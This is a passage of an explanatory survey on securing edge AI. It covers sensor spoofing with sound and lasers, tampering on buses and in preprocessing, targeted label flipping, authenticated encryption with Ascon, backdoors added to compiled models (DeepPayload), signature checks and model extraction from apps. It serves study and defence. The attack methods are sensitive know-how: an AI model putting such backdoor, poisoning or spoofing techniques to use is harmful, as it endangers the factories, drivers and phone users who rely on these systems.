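# Security of AI at the network edge: tampering, evasion, federated learning and encryption

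## What is edge AI, and why is it hard to secure?

Edge AI means running machine-learning models on or near the devices that produce the data, such as phones, cameras, vehicles, sensors and industrial controllers, instead of sending the data to a distant data centre. A car that detects pedestrians with its own computer uses edge AI, and so does a phone that unlocks when its camera captures the owner's face. Local processing gives faster answers, needs less bandwidth and keeps working when the network fails. It also keeps raw data on the device, which is important in healthcare and finance, where regulation typically limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*).

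Moving AI to the edge also makes it harder to secure. A data centre operator keeps models and data in a guarded building under one set of rules. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) contrast this with the edge, where devices from many manufacturers are scattered across factories, streets and remote sites, often within reach of strangers.

### What runs at the edge

*A Survey on Securing Image-Centric Edge Intelligence* (Tang, Hu and colleagues) describes three tiers of machines. End devices collect data and handle simple tasks. Edge servers, such as a computer in a factory's equipment room, do heavier work for nearby end devices. The cloud runs large training jobs and supervises the edge servers.

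End devices vary widely in memory and processing speed. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a Samsung phone with 8 gigabytes of memory and a 3.2-gigahertz processor, and a microcontroller board with 640 kilobytes and a 120-megahertz processor. The phone has about 12,500 times as much memory. A microcontroller is a complete small computer on one chip, used in appliances and wearables. Such chips often run on a few thousandths of a watt, according to *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of faults in small neural networks. Engineers call machine learning on them TinyML. A security measure that doesn't noticeably slow a phone may not fit on a microcontroller.

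Suppose a supplier sells vibration sensors to factories owned by different firms. Technicians bolt the sensors to motors and pumps. Each sensor has a microcontroller that runs a small model to classify the machine's vibration as normal or faulty, so the factory can replace a worn bearing before the machine breaks down.

A sensor performs edge inference when it applies its finished model to a new vibration. The supplier trained the model beforehand on larger computers, and the sensor can use it without contacting anyone. In edge training, the factories improve the model together, using recordings from all their machines. The usual method is federated learning, in which each factory computes changes to the model from its own recordings and a server combines them. Each factory's own edge server would probably compute its changes. *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2022), a survey of TinyML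 that can change after deployment, describes models fixed in a microcontroller's permanent storage. Many methods for training on the chip alter only a copy in working memory, which is lost when the power goes off.

Running a model on one device creates different security risks from training one across many devices. An eavesdropper can intercept model updates only if devices exchange them, but anyone who opens a single sensor may be able to copy the whole model from its storage. In ordinary federated learning, the server sends the complete combined model back to every participant. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe this correctly in one place, but contradict it when they argue that federated learning makes copying much harder because it splits the model among the participants.

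### The path of one prediction

An attacker can interfere at every step of a prediction in the vibration sensor. First, an accelerometer measures movement, perhaps several thousand times a second. Software then splits the readings into short windows and calculates how strong the vibration is at each frequency, since a worn bearing adds energy at characteristic frequencies. The model turns those values into a score for "faulty". Finally, another piece of code compares the score with a threshold and, if the score is higher, sends an alarm or stops the machine.

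| Stage | What happens in the sensor | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The accelerometer turns movement into numbers | Shake or damp the housing; substitute old readings from a healthy machine |
| Preprocessing | Software cuts, filters and scales the readings | Change the filter or the scaling, so that the model receives distorted values |
| Model | The chip combines the values with stored numbers and produces a score | Overwrite the stored numbers; copy them; craft a vibration that the intact model misclassifies |
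| Action | Code compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm | Raise the threshold; block or forge the alarm |

Three terms distinguish these interventions. Data tampering changes readings, records or labels before a model uses them. Model tampering changes the model itself, or the software and hardware that run it. Evasion gives an unchanged model an input that the attacker has designed to produce the wrong output. For example, an attacker who replays last month's healthy vibration readings is tampering with data and does not need to understand the model. Adding a slight tremor that changes the model's output from "faulty" to "normal" is evasion, and finding that tremor usually requires a good understanding of the model. Sen and Dasgupta warn that falsified readings could mislead predictive maintenance, which is what these sensors are used for, but they do not report a case.

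Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the recordings, or the updates a factory sends, so the finished model gives wrong results even when nobody has tampered with its sensors.

### Parameters, gradients and quantisation

The stored numbers in the table are the model's parameters. A neural network multiplies its input values by parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this through several layers. The parameters start close to random, and training adjusts them step by step until the outputs match the known answers, which here are a technician's labels of "normal" or "faulty" for each recording. Anyone who has the parameters and knows how the layers fit together can reproduce the model.

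A gradient gives the direction of each adjustment. Let L be the model's error on some recordings and θᵢ one of its parameters. The gradient contains, for every parameter, the number ∂L/∂θᵢ, which is the rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes. If the number is 2, raising the parameter by 0.01 raises the error by about 0.02, so training lowers the parameter instead. The rule is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · ∂L/∂θᵢ

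where η is a small step size. The same calculus works on inputs. Calculating ∂L/∂xⱼ for each input value xⱼ shows which small changes to a vibration would increase the error most, and an attacker who wants to evade the model can follow that list.

Quantisation makes the model small enough for the chip. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers, and quantisation replaces each with an integer of 8 or even 4 bits, which is multiplied by a shared scale to give the approximate original value. With a scale of 0.01, the parameter 0.4273 is stored as 43, which stands for 0.43. A model with 300,000 parameters takes 1.2 megabytes at 32 bits, too much for the 1 megabyte of storage on the smallest board that Huckelberry and colleagues list. At 8 bits it takes only 300 kilobytes. Quantisation also suits cheap low-power chips because many of them calculate only with integers.

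Shrinking a model may make it less secure. *The Weight of a Bit* points out that shrinking often removes the redundancy of large networks, so the integrity of the remaining memory matters more. Sources differ on whether rounding makes a model easier to fool. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the loss of precision amplifies errors and makes the model more vulnerable to crafted inputs. Huckelberry and colleagues find quantised models about as robust as their full-precision originals, but say the effects of compression are poorly understood.

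### How the edge differs from a data centre

The most obvious difference is that attackers can get physical access to edge devices. A maintenance contractor can unscrew a vibration sensor, take it home and connect a laptop to the manufacturer's debugging port. With the right equipment, they can also measure the chip's power draw during a calculation or disrupt the calculation with a voltage spike.

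Huckelberry and colleagues rate attacks on microcontrollers with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard industry scale of severity from 0 to 10. They score physical hardware attacks between 4.2 and 6.1. Intercepting messages and abusing the model-update mechanism both score 7.5, partly because the attacker can work over a nearby network connection. However, the ratings assume that the damage stays within the attacked component, which is doubtful for edge AI.

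The supplier installs the same model in every sensor. If there are 5,000 sensors, an attacker can buy one, extract the model's parameters and spend a month searching for a vibration that passes as normal. That vibration has a fair chance of working on the other 4,999, allowing for differences in mounting and background noise. A data centre may also run thousands of copies of one model, but an outsider cannot take a copy away to study, and the operator can log suspicious queries and replace every copy quickly.

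Edge devices are slow to receive updates. Sen and Dasgupta observe that firmware, the low-level software built into a device, may go unpatched for long periods while its known weaknesses accumulate. Factories have another reason to delay updates if they must stop a machine to service its sensor. Updating over the air is faster, but an attacker who takes over the update server can send malicious code to the whole fleet.

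Edge devices such as battery-powered sensors have too little memory and power to run both a model and many of the usual protections. Masking, for example, defends against power measurement by mixing random values into a calculation so that the power draw no longer depends on the secret numbers. Huckelberry and colleagues report that, in the worst case, masking needs more than seven times as many processor cycles and eleven times as much memory. Many microcontrollers also lack a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the device's other software.

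Research on the smallest devices has been thin. Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on TinyML from 2015 to 2023, but only nine on its security. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who also covered phones and other devices, selected 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. About a third of the attack papers concern crafted inputs, but none of the defence papers do. The search terms explain part of this gap, because they caught only papers that mention on-device or edge inference or similar phrases. General defences against crafted inputs do exist, but work that tests them on small hardware seems to be missing.

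### What attackers want, know and can reach

The NIST taxonomy provides a common vocabulary for describing attackers. In the current edition, from March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by three aims. An integrity attack makes the model produce the outputs the attacker wants, such as passing a failing pump as normal or flagging a healthy one and triggering a costly stoppage. An availability attack denies people timely and reliable use of the system, for instance through inputs that force long calculations and drain a sensor's battery. Poisoning that ruins the model's accuracy for everyone is also an availability attack. A privacy attack seeks secret information about the training data or the model itself, which general computer security classes under confidentiality. A competitor might want to obtain the supplier's model, or to infer from a factory's recordings how hard its machines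 are working.

They list six capabilities that an attacker may have, and most have an obvious counterpart in the factories:

- Control of training data: an employee adds recordings of worn bearings to the training set.
- Control of labels: the same employee can also mark those recordings "normal". The taxonomy calls this item "label limit", because some attacks have to succeed without it.
- Control of the model: an intruder rewrites the parameters, or a factory sends harmful updates during joint training.
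- Control of the inputs at inference: someone attaches a small vibrating motor to the pump.
- Control of source code: a programmer alters a library that the supplier uses to build the model.
- Query access: an attacker submits vibrations to a sensor and records its answers.

What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can do. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most query it. Under the taxonomy's definition, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Many researchers use "white-box" more loosely, for any attacker who has the model's parameters. This looser sense suits edge devices better, because someone who steals a sensor gets the parameters but seldom the training data.

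Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box attacks mainly as a worst case for testing defences. That ranking makes sense for a model behind a web service, but it is much less convincing for one that the supplier ships to thousands of customers, which is why Tang and colleagues expect grey-box and white-box attacks at the edge. However, phone software such as TensorFlow Lite often stores models in a form that can run but cannot calculate gradients, so an attacker who copies the file must first rebuild a version that can.

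The taxonomy also has a gap for edge devices. It leaves conventional attacks on the underlying platform to other classifications, and opening a sensor to rewrite its firmware is such an attack. Tsiatsikas and colleagues give physical attacks their own category, but this mixes methods with goals, since an attacker may open a device to steal the model, corrupt it or switch it off.

An attacker's position also matters. Tang and colleagues separate outsiders, who listen to traffic or alter it, from participants in the joint work. A participant may be openly malicious and send false data, or "honest-but-curious", following every rule of the protocol while trying to learn others' secrets from the messages it receives. In the factories, this could be a rival firm that takes part in training or the supplier that runs the server.

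Engineers propose federated learning so that the factories can train a shared model while each keeps its raw recordings on site. They propose encryption so that someone who taps the network or opens a device cannot read the data, updates or models, or change them without being detected.

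## How can data be tampered with before a model uses it?

A vibration reading travels by wire from the accelerometer to the microcontroller, then is stored in memory and preprocessed before it reaches the model. If the supplier also wants it for training, it crosses the factory's network to a database. An attacker can change the reading at any of these points. An attacker standing next to the pump can also corrupt the reading at its source by making the accelerometer measure a movement that isn't there.

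### False signals at the sensor

An accelerometer chip contains a tiny weight on springs and a circuit that measures how far the weight moves. Loud sound also moves the weight, especially at the frequency where the springs resonate. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, played sound at resonant frequencies to 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could bias the readings of 75% of the models and gained fuller control of the output on 65%. They also used a five-dollar speaker to add false steps to a Fitbit's count.

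The tones are far above the frequencies the chip is meant to measure, so the attack exploits how the chip samples them. Suppose the factory sensor takes 4,000 readings a second and someone plays a tone of 8,120 hertz. The weight completes slightly more than two swings between readings. Each reading is therefore taken slightly later in the swing than the last, and together the readings trace a slow wave of 120 hertz (8,120 − 2 × 4,000). If a worn bearing in this pump would also vibrate at 120 hertz, a healthy pump looks faulty. A filter in front of the sampling circuit should block the tone, but on many chips enough of it gets through for the attack to work.

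Hiding a real fault with sound would be much harder. The attacker would have to cancel the bearing's vibration with a wave of equal strength and opposite phase, and keep adjusting the wave as the motor's speed drifted. It would be simpler to dampen the vibration with a rubber pad under the sensor.

Attackers can use light to send false signals to a microphone from a distance. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) found that microphones respond to a laser whose brightness varies like a sound wave. They used one to give commands to voice assistants from up to 110 metres away.

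Vehicles that use lidar, which measures distances by timing the echoes of laser pulses, have a similar weakness. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) hid real obstacles from lidar by firing pulses that it registered as echoes from objects right in front of it. Driving software discards points that close, and the obstacle's true echoes were lost with them. In tests with a moving vehicle, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. The obstacle detector itself worked correctly, but most of the obstacle was missing from the data it received.

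None of these attacks requires the model's parameters, unlike the small perturbations that an attacker computes against a particular model.

### Changed messages in transit

Sensors usually send readings to the processor over a bus, a simple set of wires with no encryption. SPI (serial peripheral interface) is a common type. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) lists several attacks on such connections. In one, researchers manipulated the SPI messages of fingerprint readers in phones to get past the limit on failed attempts. In another, injected commands changed the operating mode or sampling rate of a drone's sensors.

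An attacker could also mislead the vibration model by changing the sampling rate, even though every reading would be genuine. If the attacker halves the rate to 2,000 readings a second while the software still assumes 4,000, a vibration at 120 hertz appears at 240 hertz. The model then checks the wrong frequency for signs of the worn bearing.

A fake sensor can endanger the processor that reads it as well as the measurement. Noori and Shepherd cite an August 2026 security advisory from Bosch about the software it supplies for reading its sensors. A malformed reply from a spoofed or compromised sensor could corrupt the memory of the processor that requested the reading.

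Messages between machines travel further, and more people can reach them. Tang and colleagues point out that false data injected on the way can distort training as well as single predictions. If the factory's sensors send their readings to an edge server by radio, someone who controls the gateway between them can rewrite a reading, hold it back or resend an old one.

### Altered stored records

Any program that can write to the memory holding a sensor reading can replace the reading before a model uses it. Noori and Shepherd mention an attack on Android in which a helper service, started through the phone's debugging interface, let malicious apps read and inject sensor data used by other apps.

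Access rules are supposed to prevent tampering, but they work only if the settings are correct everywhere along the data's path. A flaw in Qualcomm's trusted execution environment let one trusted application read from an SPI connection that another had opened. On some NXP chips, insecure default settings let ordinary software bypass memory protection. On the small open-source processor that Noori and Shepherd used, the memory rules restrict the processor but not the direct memory access controller, a circuit that moves data without the processor's help.

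The people with the strongest motive to change long-term records may have legitimate access to them. A maintenance manager who skipped an inspection could delete a bad week from the edge server, or replace it with readings from a healthy pump. A supplier who later trains a model on those records could not detect the change from the values alone.

### Altered preprocessing

Developers who protect the model file often leave the preprocessing code exposed. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked this code in Android apps that use ML Kit, Google's library of ready-made models for tasks such as face detection. Before an ML Kit model processes a picture, the app stores it in an object that also records its height, width and rotation. The model needs the correct rotation to process the picture the right way up.

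Sang and colleagues took an app apart with standard tools, found the code that creates this object, changed the values the object stores and put the app back together. In one of their listings, they set the rotation to 180 degrees. The model file stayed the same, so checking it would not reveal the tampering.

Many developers obfuscate their code by replacing names with meaningless ones, but this gave little protection. Obfuscation leaves numbers unchanged, and ML Kit marks image formats with distinctive numbers such as 842094169, so a script could find the right code by searching for them.

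Sang and colleagues identified 517 apps that run models with TensorFlow Lite among 1,046 apps on Google Play. Of the 517, 320 used ML Kit, and the researchers inserted malicious code into 261 of those (81.56%). This percentage measures how many apps they could modify and is weaker evidence of how many would fail in use. They show failures in only two apps, where face detection and selfie segmentation (separating a person from the background) stopped working. They say most of the modified apps they picked at random for testing also malfunctioned, but give no count. The attack doesn't affect copies already on people's phones, so a victim would have to install the altered copy, probably from a third-party app store.

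Anyone who can rewrite the vibration sensor's software could easily use the same trick. If they changed a line that multiplies each reading by 1 so that it multiplies by 0.5, the readings sent to the model would make a badly shaking pump seem to be shaking only mildly.

### Flipped labels in a central training set

Label flipping changes the labels on recordings without altering the recordings themselves. Suppose the supplier keeps 1,000 labelled recordings from all the factories in one database. In 40 of them, the vibration is moderately strong, which usually means early wear. Technicians correctly labelled 36 of these "faulty" and 4 "normal". A model that can't tell the 40 recordings apart learns to give each a score of about 36/40 = 0.90, well above an alarm threshold of 0.5.

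An intruder now changes 17 of the 36 "faulty" labels to "normal". The score falls to about 19/40 = 0.475, and the finished model treats early wear as normal. This took changes to only 1.7% of the labels in the database. Random flipping would be far less efficient. If the intruder flipped a fraction *f* of all labels at random, the expected score would be

0.9(1 − f) + 0.1f = 0.9 − 0.8f

which drops below 0.5 only when the intruder flips more than half the database.

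The supplier could easily miss the targeted version. Judged by the correct labels, the model's errors on the 40 recordings rise from 4 to 36, so its accuracy on the whole set falls by 3.2 percentage points. If the supplier tests the model against the altered database, only 19 of the 40 count as errors and accuracy seems to fall by 1.5 points. The supplier could get the true figure from a small test set stored separately.

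This is one argument for federated learning. If each factory keeps its own recordings and labels, there is no central database to alter, and an intruder would have to break into one factory after another to carry out the same attack. However, the supplier can no longer inspect the labels either, and a dishonest factory can still poison the model through the updates it sends.

### How authenticated encryption detects a change

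Encryption alone hides a reading but doesn't necessarily stop someone from changing it. Many ciphers combine the message with a stream of secret bits, so flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted message. Suppose the sensor sends a vibration strength of 640, in thousandths of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. In binary, 640 is 512 + 128. An attacker who knows the message format can flip the bit worth 512 without knowing the key, and the receiver will decrypt the reading as 128, a much weaker vibration.

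Authenticated encryption adds a tag that exposes the change. It works as follows:

1. The supplier stores the same secret key *K*, typically 128 random bits, in the sensor and in the receiver.
2. For each message, the sensor chooses a nonce *N*, a value that it never uses again with that key. A counter is enough.
3. The cipher takes the key, the nonce and the reading *P*, and produces a ciphertext *C* and a tag *T*. It can also take associated data *A*, such as the sensor's serial number, which stays readable but which the tag protects.
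4. The sensor sends the nonce, the associated data, the ciphertext and the tag.
5. The receiver calculates the tag again with its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, it discards the message.

In symbols,

Encrypt(K, N, A, P) = (C, T)

Decrypt(K, N, A, C, T) = P if the tag is correct, and an error otherwise.

An attacker without the key can do little better than guess the tag, and a single guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. If the attacker flips the bit worth 512, the tag the receiver computes no longer matches the one sent, and the false value of 128 never reaches the model.

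The nonce must be new each time because many ciphers derive their secret bits from the key and nonce. If a sensor uses the same pair for two readings, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts to see which bits of the readings differ. With some ciphers, repeated nonces also help an attacker forge tags.

### Why small devices got their own cipher

Authenticated encryption usually uses AES-GCM. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, scrambles 16 bytes at a time through at least ten rounds of substitution and mixing. GCM adds an authentication tag, computed with a form of multiplication on 128-bit numbers. Laptop processors have special instructions for this work, but a simple microcontroller has to do it in many small steps.

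The time and energy needed for encryption vary widely between small processors. *SAILOR* (2026), a design for a very small processor, includes measurements of AES with a 128-bit key on other small processors. The benchmark's encryption took 705 microseconds and 563 nanojoules of energy on PicoRV32. It took 4,064 microseconds and 2,490 nanojoules on SERV, an even smaller processor that saves space by handling one bit at a time.

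*Rapidly Deployable IoT Architecture with Data Security* describes tests of several ciphers on off-the-shelf parts. On a 32-bit microcontroller, AES took 281.5 milliseconds in software, longer than either of two lightweight ciphers, but the same microcontroller's built-in AES circuit was the fastest option tested.

NIST began looking for a cipher suited to small devices in 2015. It received 57 submissions, chose the Ascon family in February 2023 and released a draft standard in November 2024. It published the final version, SP 800-232, in August 2025. NIST intends the standard for even the smallest networked devices.

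Ascon operates on a state of 320 bits, or 40 bytes, arranged as five 64-bit words. Its authenticated encryption version, Ascon-AEAD128, uses a key, nonce and tag of 128 bits each and runs in four phases, according to the designers' documentation hosted by TU Graz, an Austrian university. Initialisation fills the state with the key, the nonce and a 64-bit constant, then scrambles it. The second phase mixes in the associated data. The third combines each 16-byte block of the message with part of the state using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result is the ciphertext, which also replaces that part of the state, so all later steps depend on it. Finalisation mixes in the key again, scrambles the state and extracts the tag.

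The scrambling uses only simple operations on whole words. One step, for example, is

S₀ ← S₀ ⊕ (S₀ ⋙ 19) ⊕ (S₀ ⋙ 28)

which XORs the first word with two copies of itself, rotated by 19 and 28 places. Even a cheap processor can do this without lookup tables.

Sönmez Turan, McKay and colleagues (2023), in *Status Report on the Final Round of the NIST Lightweight Cryptography Standardization*, compared the ten finalists with AES-GCM on eight microcontrollers. Ascon needed less program memory than AES-GCM on all eight and was faster at encryption and decryption. The report also gives speeds on two larger processors, one with AES instructions and one without. The table shows these in cycles per byte, so lower numbers are better. Each test used a message and associated data of the same length.

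| Processor | Length of message | AES-GCM | Ascon |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AES instructions | 64 bytes | 8.09 | 15.01 |
| With AES instructions | 1,536 bytes | 1.23 | 10.80 |
| Without AES instructions | 64 bytes | 120.61 | 69.55 |
| Without AES instructions | 1,536 bytes | 56.45 | 52.05 |

Ascon's advantage is greatest for short messages on plain processors, and many sensors work this way. A supplier whose chip already has an AES circuit has little reason to switch for speed. Ascon also wasn't the fastest finalist on every processor. In one set of tests on the ESP32, a popular 32-bit microcontroller, the finalist SPARKLE was the only one that consistently beat ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely used cipher. These tests predate the final standard, so the standardised version of Ascon may perform somewhat differently.

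Tsiatsikas and colleagues repeat a finding by Huckelberry and colleagues that TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, is computationally infeasible for TinyML. That seems too sweeping. Much of the computation in TLS is the public-key calculations that set up a connection, and a sensor with a key installed at the factory can skip them. Sönmez Turan and colleagues also cite a study that benchmarked a modified version of TLS on microcontrollers, where optimised Ascon code ran faster and used less storage and memory than ChaCha20-Poly1305.

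### A changed reading, a replay and a lie

Noori and Shepherd built a system that uses authenticated encryption to protect sensor readings inside a single device. Trusted software first configures an accelerometer, then gives a small hardware controller exclusive access to it until the next restart. The controller encrypts each measurement with Ascon as soon as it arrives. Ordinary software carries the encrypted packet through memory but never has the key. A new processor instruction decrypts the packet and releases the reading only if the authentication tag is correct.

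Suppose the factory's sensors worked this way and message 501 contained the reading 640. If malicious software altered the message in memory, the tag would no longer match. Noori and Shepherd tested a mismatch by changing one or more bits of the tag. The hardware returned zero and left its "authenticated" signal off, then accepted the next valid packet. The program has to check that signal because a genuine reading can also be zero.

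A replay is harder to catch. An attacker who recorded message 212 when the pump was new can send it again after the bearing wears out, and its tag will still be correct because the sensor produced it. To reject it, the receiver must keep a record of the last message number it accepted, such as 501, and accept only higher numbers. The attacker can't renumber the old message as 502, because the number is part of the nonce and changing it invalidates the tag.

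Restarting the device would reset the counter and make old messages look new. To prevent this, the hardware picks a random 96-bit value at each start and includes it in every nonce. Noori and Shepherd describe tests with altered and incomplete tags but none with replayed packets, so their claim about replays is based on reasoning about the design.

Counters can also run out. Their 32-bit counter would last more than a year at 100 readings a second but only about 12 days at 4,000. The device must then choose a new random value or a new key to avoid repeating nonces.

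Even a perfect counter doesn't prove that a reading is recent. An attacker could hold back messages 502 to 600 for a day and then deliver them in order, and the receiver would accept them all. Noori and Shepherd acknowledge that their numbers establish order, not age, and leave a time limit for future work. Numbering does help detect tampering with stored records. If each record has a number and a tag, and the key is somewhere the maintenance manager can't reach, an auditor can detect a deleted week from the gap in the numbers and an edited week from its invalid tags.

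These protections fail if someone alters the movement that the sensor measures. If someone slips a rubber pad under the accelerometer, the chip measures a gentle vibration, the controller encrypts it and the receiver finds a valid tag. The tag shows that the message came from a device with the key and hasn't been changed since, but not that the measurement reflects the pump's actual vibration. Noori and Shepherd explicitly exclude manipulation of the physical quantity from their claims, along with physical attacks on the sensor and circuit board. Flipped labels can also pass these checks if an employee enters them from an authorised account.

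Encryption took very little time in this system. A protected reading needs 5,191 processor cycles, including 4,901 to fetch it from the accelerometer and only 30 for the two Ascon circuits. When running continuously, the system takes 5,259 cycles per reading. At 4,000 readings a second, it would use about 21% of the capacity of the prototype's 100-megahertz processor, though the prototype's accelerometer supplies only 100 new measurements a second.

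Power and message size are bigger concerns. Estimated power consumption rises from 118 to 368 milliwatts, mostly because of the additional circuits. These estimates come from design software for a reprogrammable chip, which typically uses much more power than a purpose-built one, so they are a poor guide to how much power a battery-powered sensor would use. Each four-byte measurement also becomes a 24-byte packet. A sensor that sends its data by radio would do better to encrypt a whole window of readings at once. For a window of 1,024 two-byte readings, a 16-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag add less than 2% to the size of the data.

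### Checking readings against the physical world

A valid tag can't expose a false movement, so the system has to judge whether the reading is believable, for example by comparing sensors. The factory could fit a second accelerometer from another manufacturer, with a different resonant frequency, so a tone that fools one is unlikely to affect the other in the same way. A rubber pad under both would still fool them, but the motor's current and temperature might reveal the fault.

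Another way to detect tampering is to check the data against physical laws. A bearing's characteristic frequencies rise and fall with shaft speed, so if the motor speeds up by 10%, a bearing vibration at 120 hertz should move to 132. A tone from a loudspeaker or a recording from last month will probably stay at the same frequency. Worn bearings also rarely improve on their own, so a strong fault signal that disappears without maintenance is suspicious.

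Trippel and colleagues proposed taking readings at slightly random moments, which can block some false signals before any comparison. The high-pitched tone then no longer lines up with the sampling, so it produces noise instead of a convincing slow wave. This mitigates the simpler of their two attacks, but it can't restore a signal that sound has already distorted in the chip's amplifier.

A plausibility check can catch many fake objects in lidar data. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that use laser pulses to create a fake car in front of a vehicle. About 80% of these attacks succeeded against the models they tested. A real car blocks the laser beams and hides what is behind it, whereas a few fake points don't. When Sun and colleagues checked for this difference, the success rate fell to 5.5%. The check is designed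 to detect fake objects, so it is of little use when an attacker removes a real one from the data. Cao and colleagues later showed that their removal attack worked despite two published defences.

The 5.5% covers only attacks that the check misses. False alarms matter just as much when a supplier has thousands of devices. If 5,000 sensors each checked their readings once a minute and wrongly raised an alarm in 0.1% of checks, there would be 7,200 false alarms a day from 7.2 million checks, and technicians would soon ignore them. Requiring three failed checks in a row would cut this to about one false alarm every 139 days if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, because a loose mounting that makes one check fail will also make the next two fail.

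A more tolerant threshold also reduces false alarms, but it lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected. An attacker who knows how much disagreement the system accepts can change a reading by slightly less than that, or shift it a little each day so that the system treats the change as normal ageing.

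## How can the model or the device itself be altered?

A sensor that accepts only authenticated readings can still give the wrong answer if someone has changed the model that interprets them. The supplier's model is a file containing the parameters and a description of how the chip should combine them. An attacker can rewrite that file in storage, flip bits in the parameters in memory, or take over the software and chips that do the calculation. Many attackers first copy the model so they can study it on their own equipment, for instance to prepare an evasion attack.

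### A hidden branch in a model file

Developers usually ship a model in compiled form, with its parameters frozen and the parts needed for training removed. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to a compiled model without retraining it or seeing its training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Earlier attacks had to poison the training data or retrain the model. One also used triggers made of irregular pixels, which are hard to reproduce in front of a camera, whereas DeepPayload's trigger can be an ordinary object.

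The attack leaves the original network intact and adds a bypass from its input to its output. The bypass starts with a trigger detector, a small separate network that the attacker trains in advance on public pictures, altered to show the trigger at many sizes and positions. It ends with a module that chooses between the model's own answer and the attacker's. Neural networks have no "if" statement, so Li and colleagues built one from arithmetic. Let *b* be the original output, *a* the attacker's output and *m* a number that is 1 when the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise. The final output is

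y = m·a + (1 − m)·b

The formula returns *a* when the trigger is present and *b*, the original answer, when it is not. Li and colleagues give the example of a smart camera that raises an alarm for every trespasser except one who holds up the trigger object.

In tests on photographs from 30 users, the detector found 89.3% of the triggers, and 97.4% of its detections were correct. The share of correct detections would be much lower for a camera that encounters the trigger once a year, because even rare false detections would then outnumber real ones. False detections might also expose the backdoor. Across five well-known models, the bypass added less than 2 milliseconds to each prediction and reduced accuracy by no more than 1.4%.

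Li and colleagues then examined 116 Android apps that use deep learning and found 54 whose model they could easily replace with a backdoored one. Some of the apps used models for face authentication or traffic sign recognition. As with the altered ML Kit apps, an attacker would still have to get the modified copy onto a victim's phone.

In the vibration sensor, the trigger might be three sharp knocks on the housing, after which the model would report "normal" whatever the state of the bearing. Tests with ordinary recordings would almost certainly miss this. Li and colleagues note that existing methods of finding backdoors need either further training or a large set of samples, which the owner of a finished device seldom has. Checking whether the model file still matches the supplier's release is much easier.

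### What a signature on the model checks

The supplier calculates a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and signs the hash with a private key. The sensor holds the matching public key. Before loading the model, it recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. If someone has added a bypass to the file, the new hash doesn't match the signed one, and the sensor rejects the file.

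A signature doesn't help if the attacker can also rewrite the code that verifies it. On Android, for example, the developer's signature covers the whole app, including any model inside. But an attacker can sign an altered app with a different key, and a phone without the original installed will accept it as a new app.

A device may also check its models too early to catch later tampering. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, studied the models that Apple builds into its operating systems for tasks such as filtering text messages. Apple keeps many of them on a sealed, read-only part of the storage and verifies the seal when the device starts. The researchers observed no further check when the system loaded a model. On a virtual iOS 26.1 device that they had jailbroken (stripped of Apple's restrictions), they suspended the seal and changed 16 bytes in the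 weight file of a model that predicts the user's interactions. The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs, and its answer for the eighth became an exact tie.

The test was very small, with only eight inputs. An attacker with that much control of a phone could also do worse than change predictions. Agyemang and colleagues did not report this finding to Apple. Still, 16 bytes hold only four 32-bit parameters, and a check at startup cannot detect later changes.

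Signatures are harder to use when a model is meant to change. Eleven of the Apple model bundles include hooks that let the device retrain them. After legitimate retraining, the file no longer matches the supplier's signature, so the device has to sign the new version itself with a key that malicious software can't use.

### How often can attackers copy models from apps?

Early studies found that many developers did not protect their models. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) analysed 46,753 Android apps from the Chinese and American markets and found that 41% of those with machine learning left their models unprotected. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), 66% of the protected models in that study could still be extracted. If both percentages referred to the same set of models, about 80% could have been copied (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66).

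A larger study in 2024 had similar results. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise the study, in which researchers examined about 210,000 Android apps and extracted 48.81% of all the models they found, or 33.83% when they counted each distinct model once. The difference suggests that models reused in many apps were easier to extract than those made for a single app.

A copied model is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to prepare its inputs. DeMistify, a tool published the same year, solves this by reusing the app's own code around the model. It ran models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%).

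In the most recent count, Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from Apple phones, tablets, televisions and computers, and found readable parameters in 368 of them (32%). The count covers Apple's built-in models, so it can't show whether app developers have improved since 2024. Many of the files are copies of one another. For instance, all 22 models that Apple ships in one older format for the iPad are identical to their iPhone versions. An attack developed on one product may therefore work on another.

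The test for readable parameters was also lenient. It sampled each separate weight file and accepted values that looked like ordinary 32-bit numbers, even if they were all the same. Excluding files that passed only because of these identical values reduces the number of exposed weight files from 281 to 238 and their total size from about 370 to 177 mebibytes.

### Why encrypted storage doesn't always stop copying

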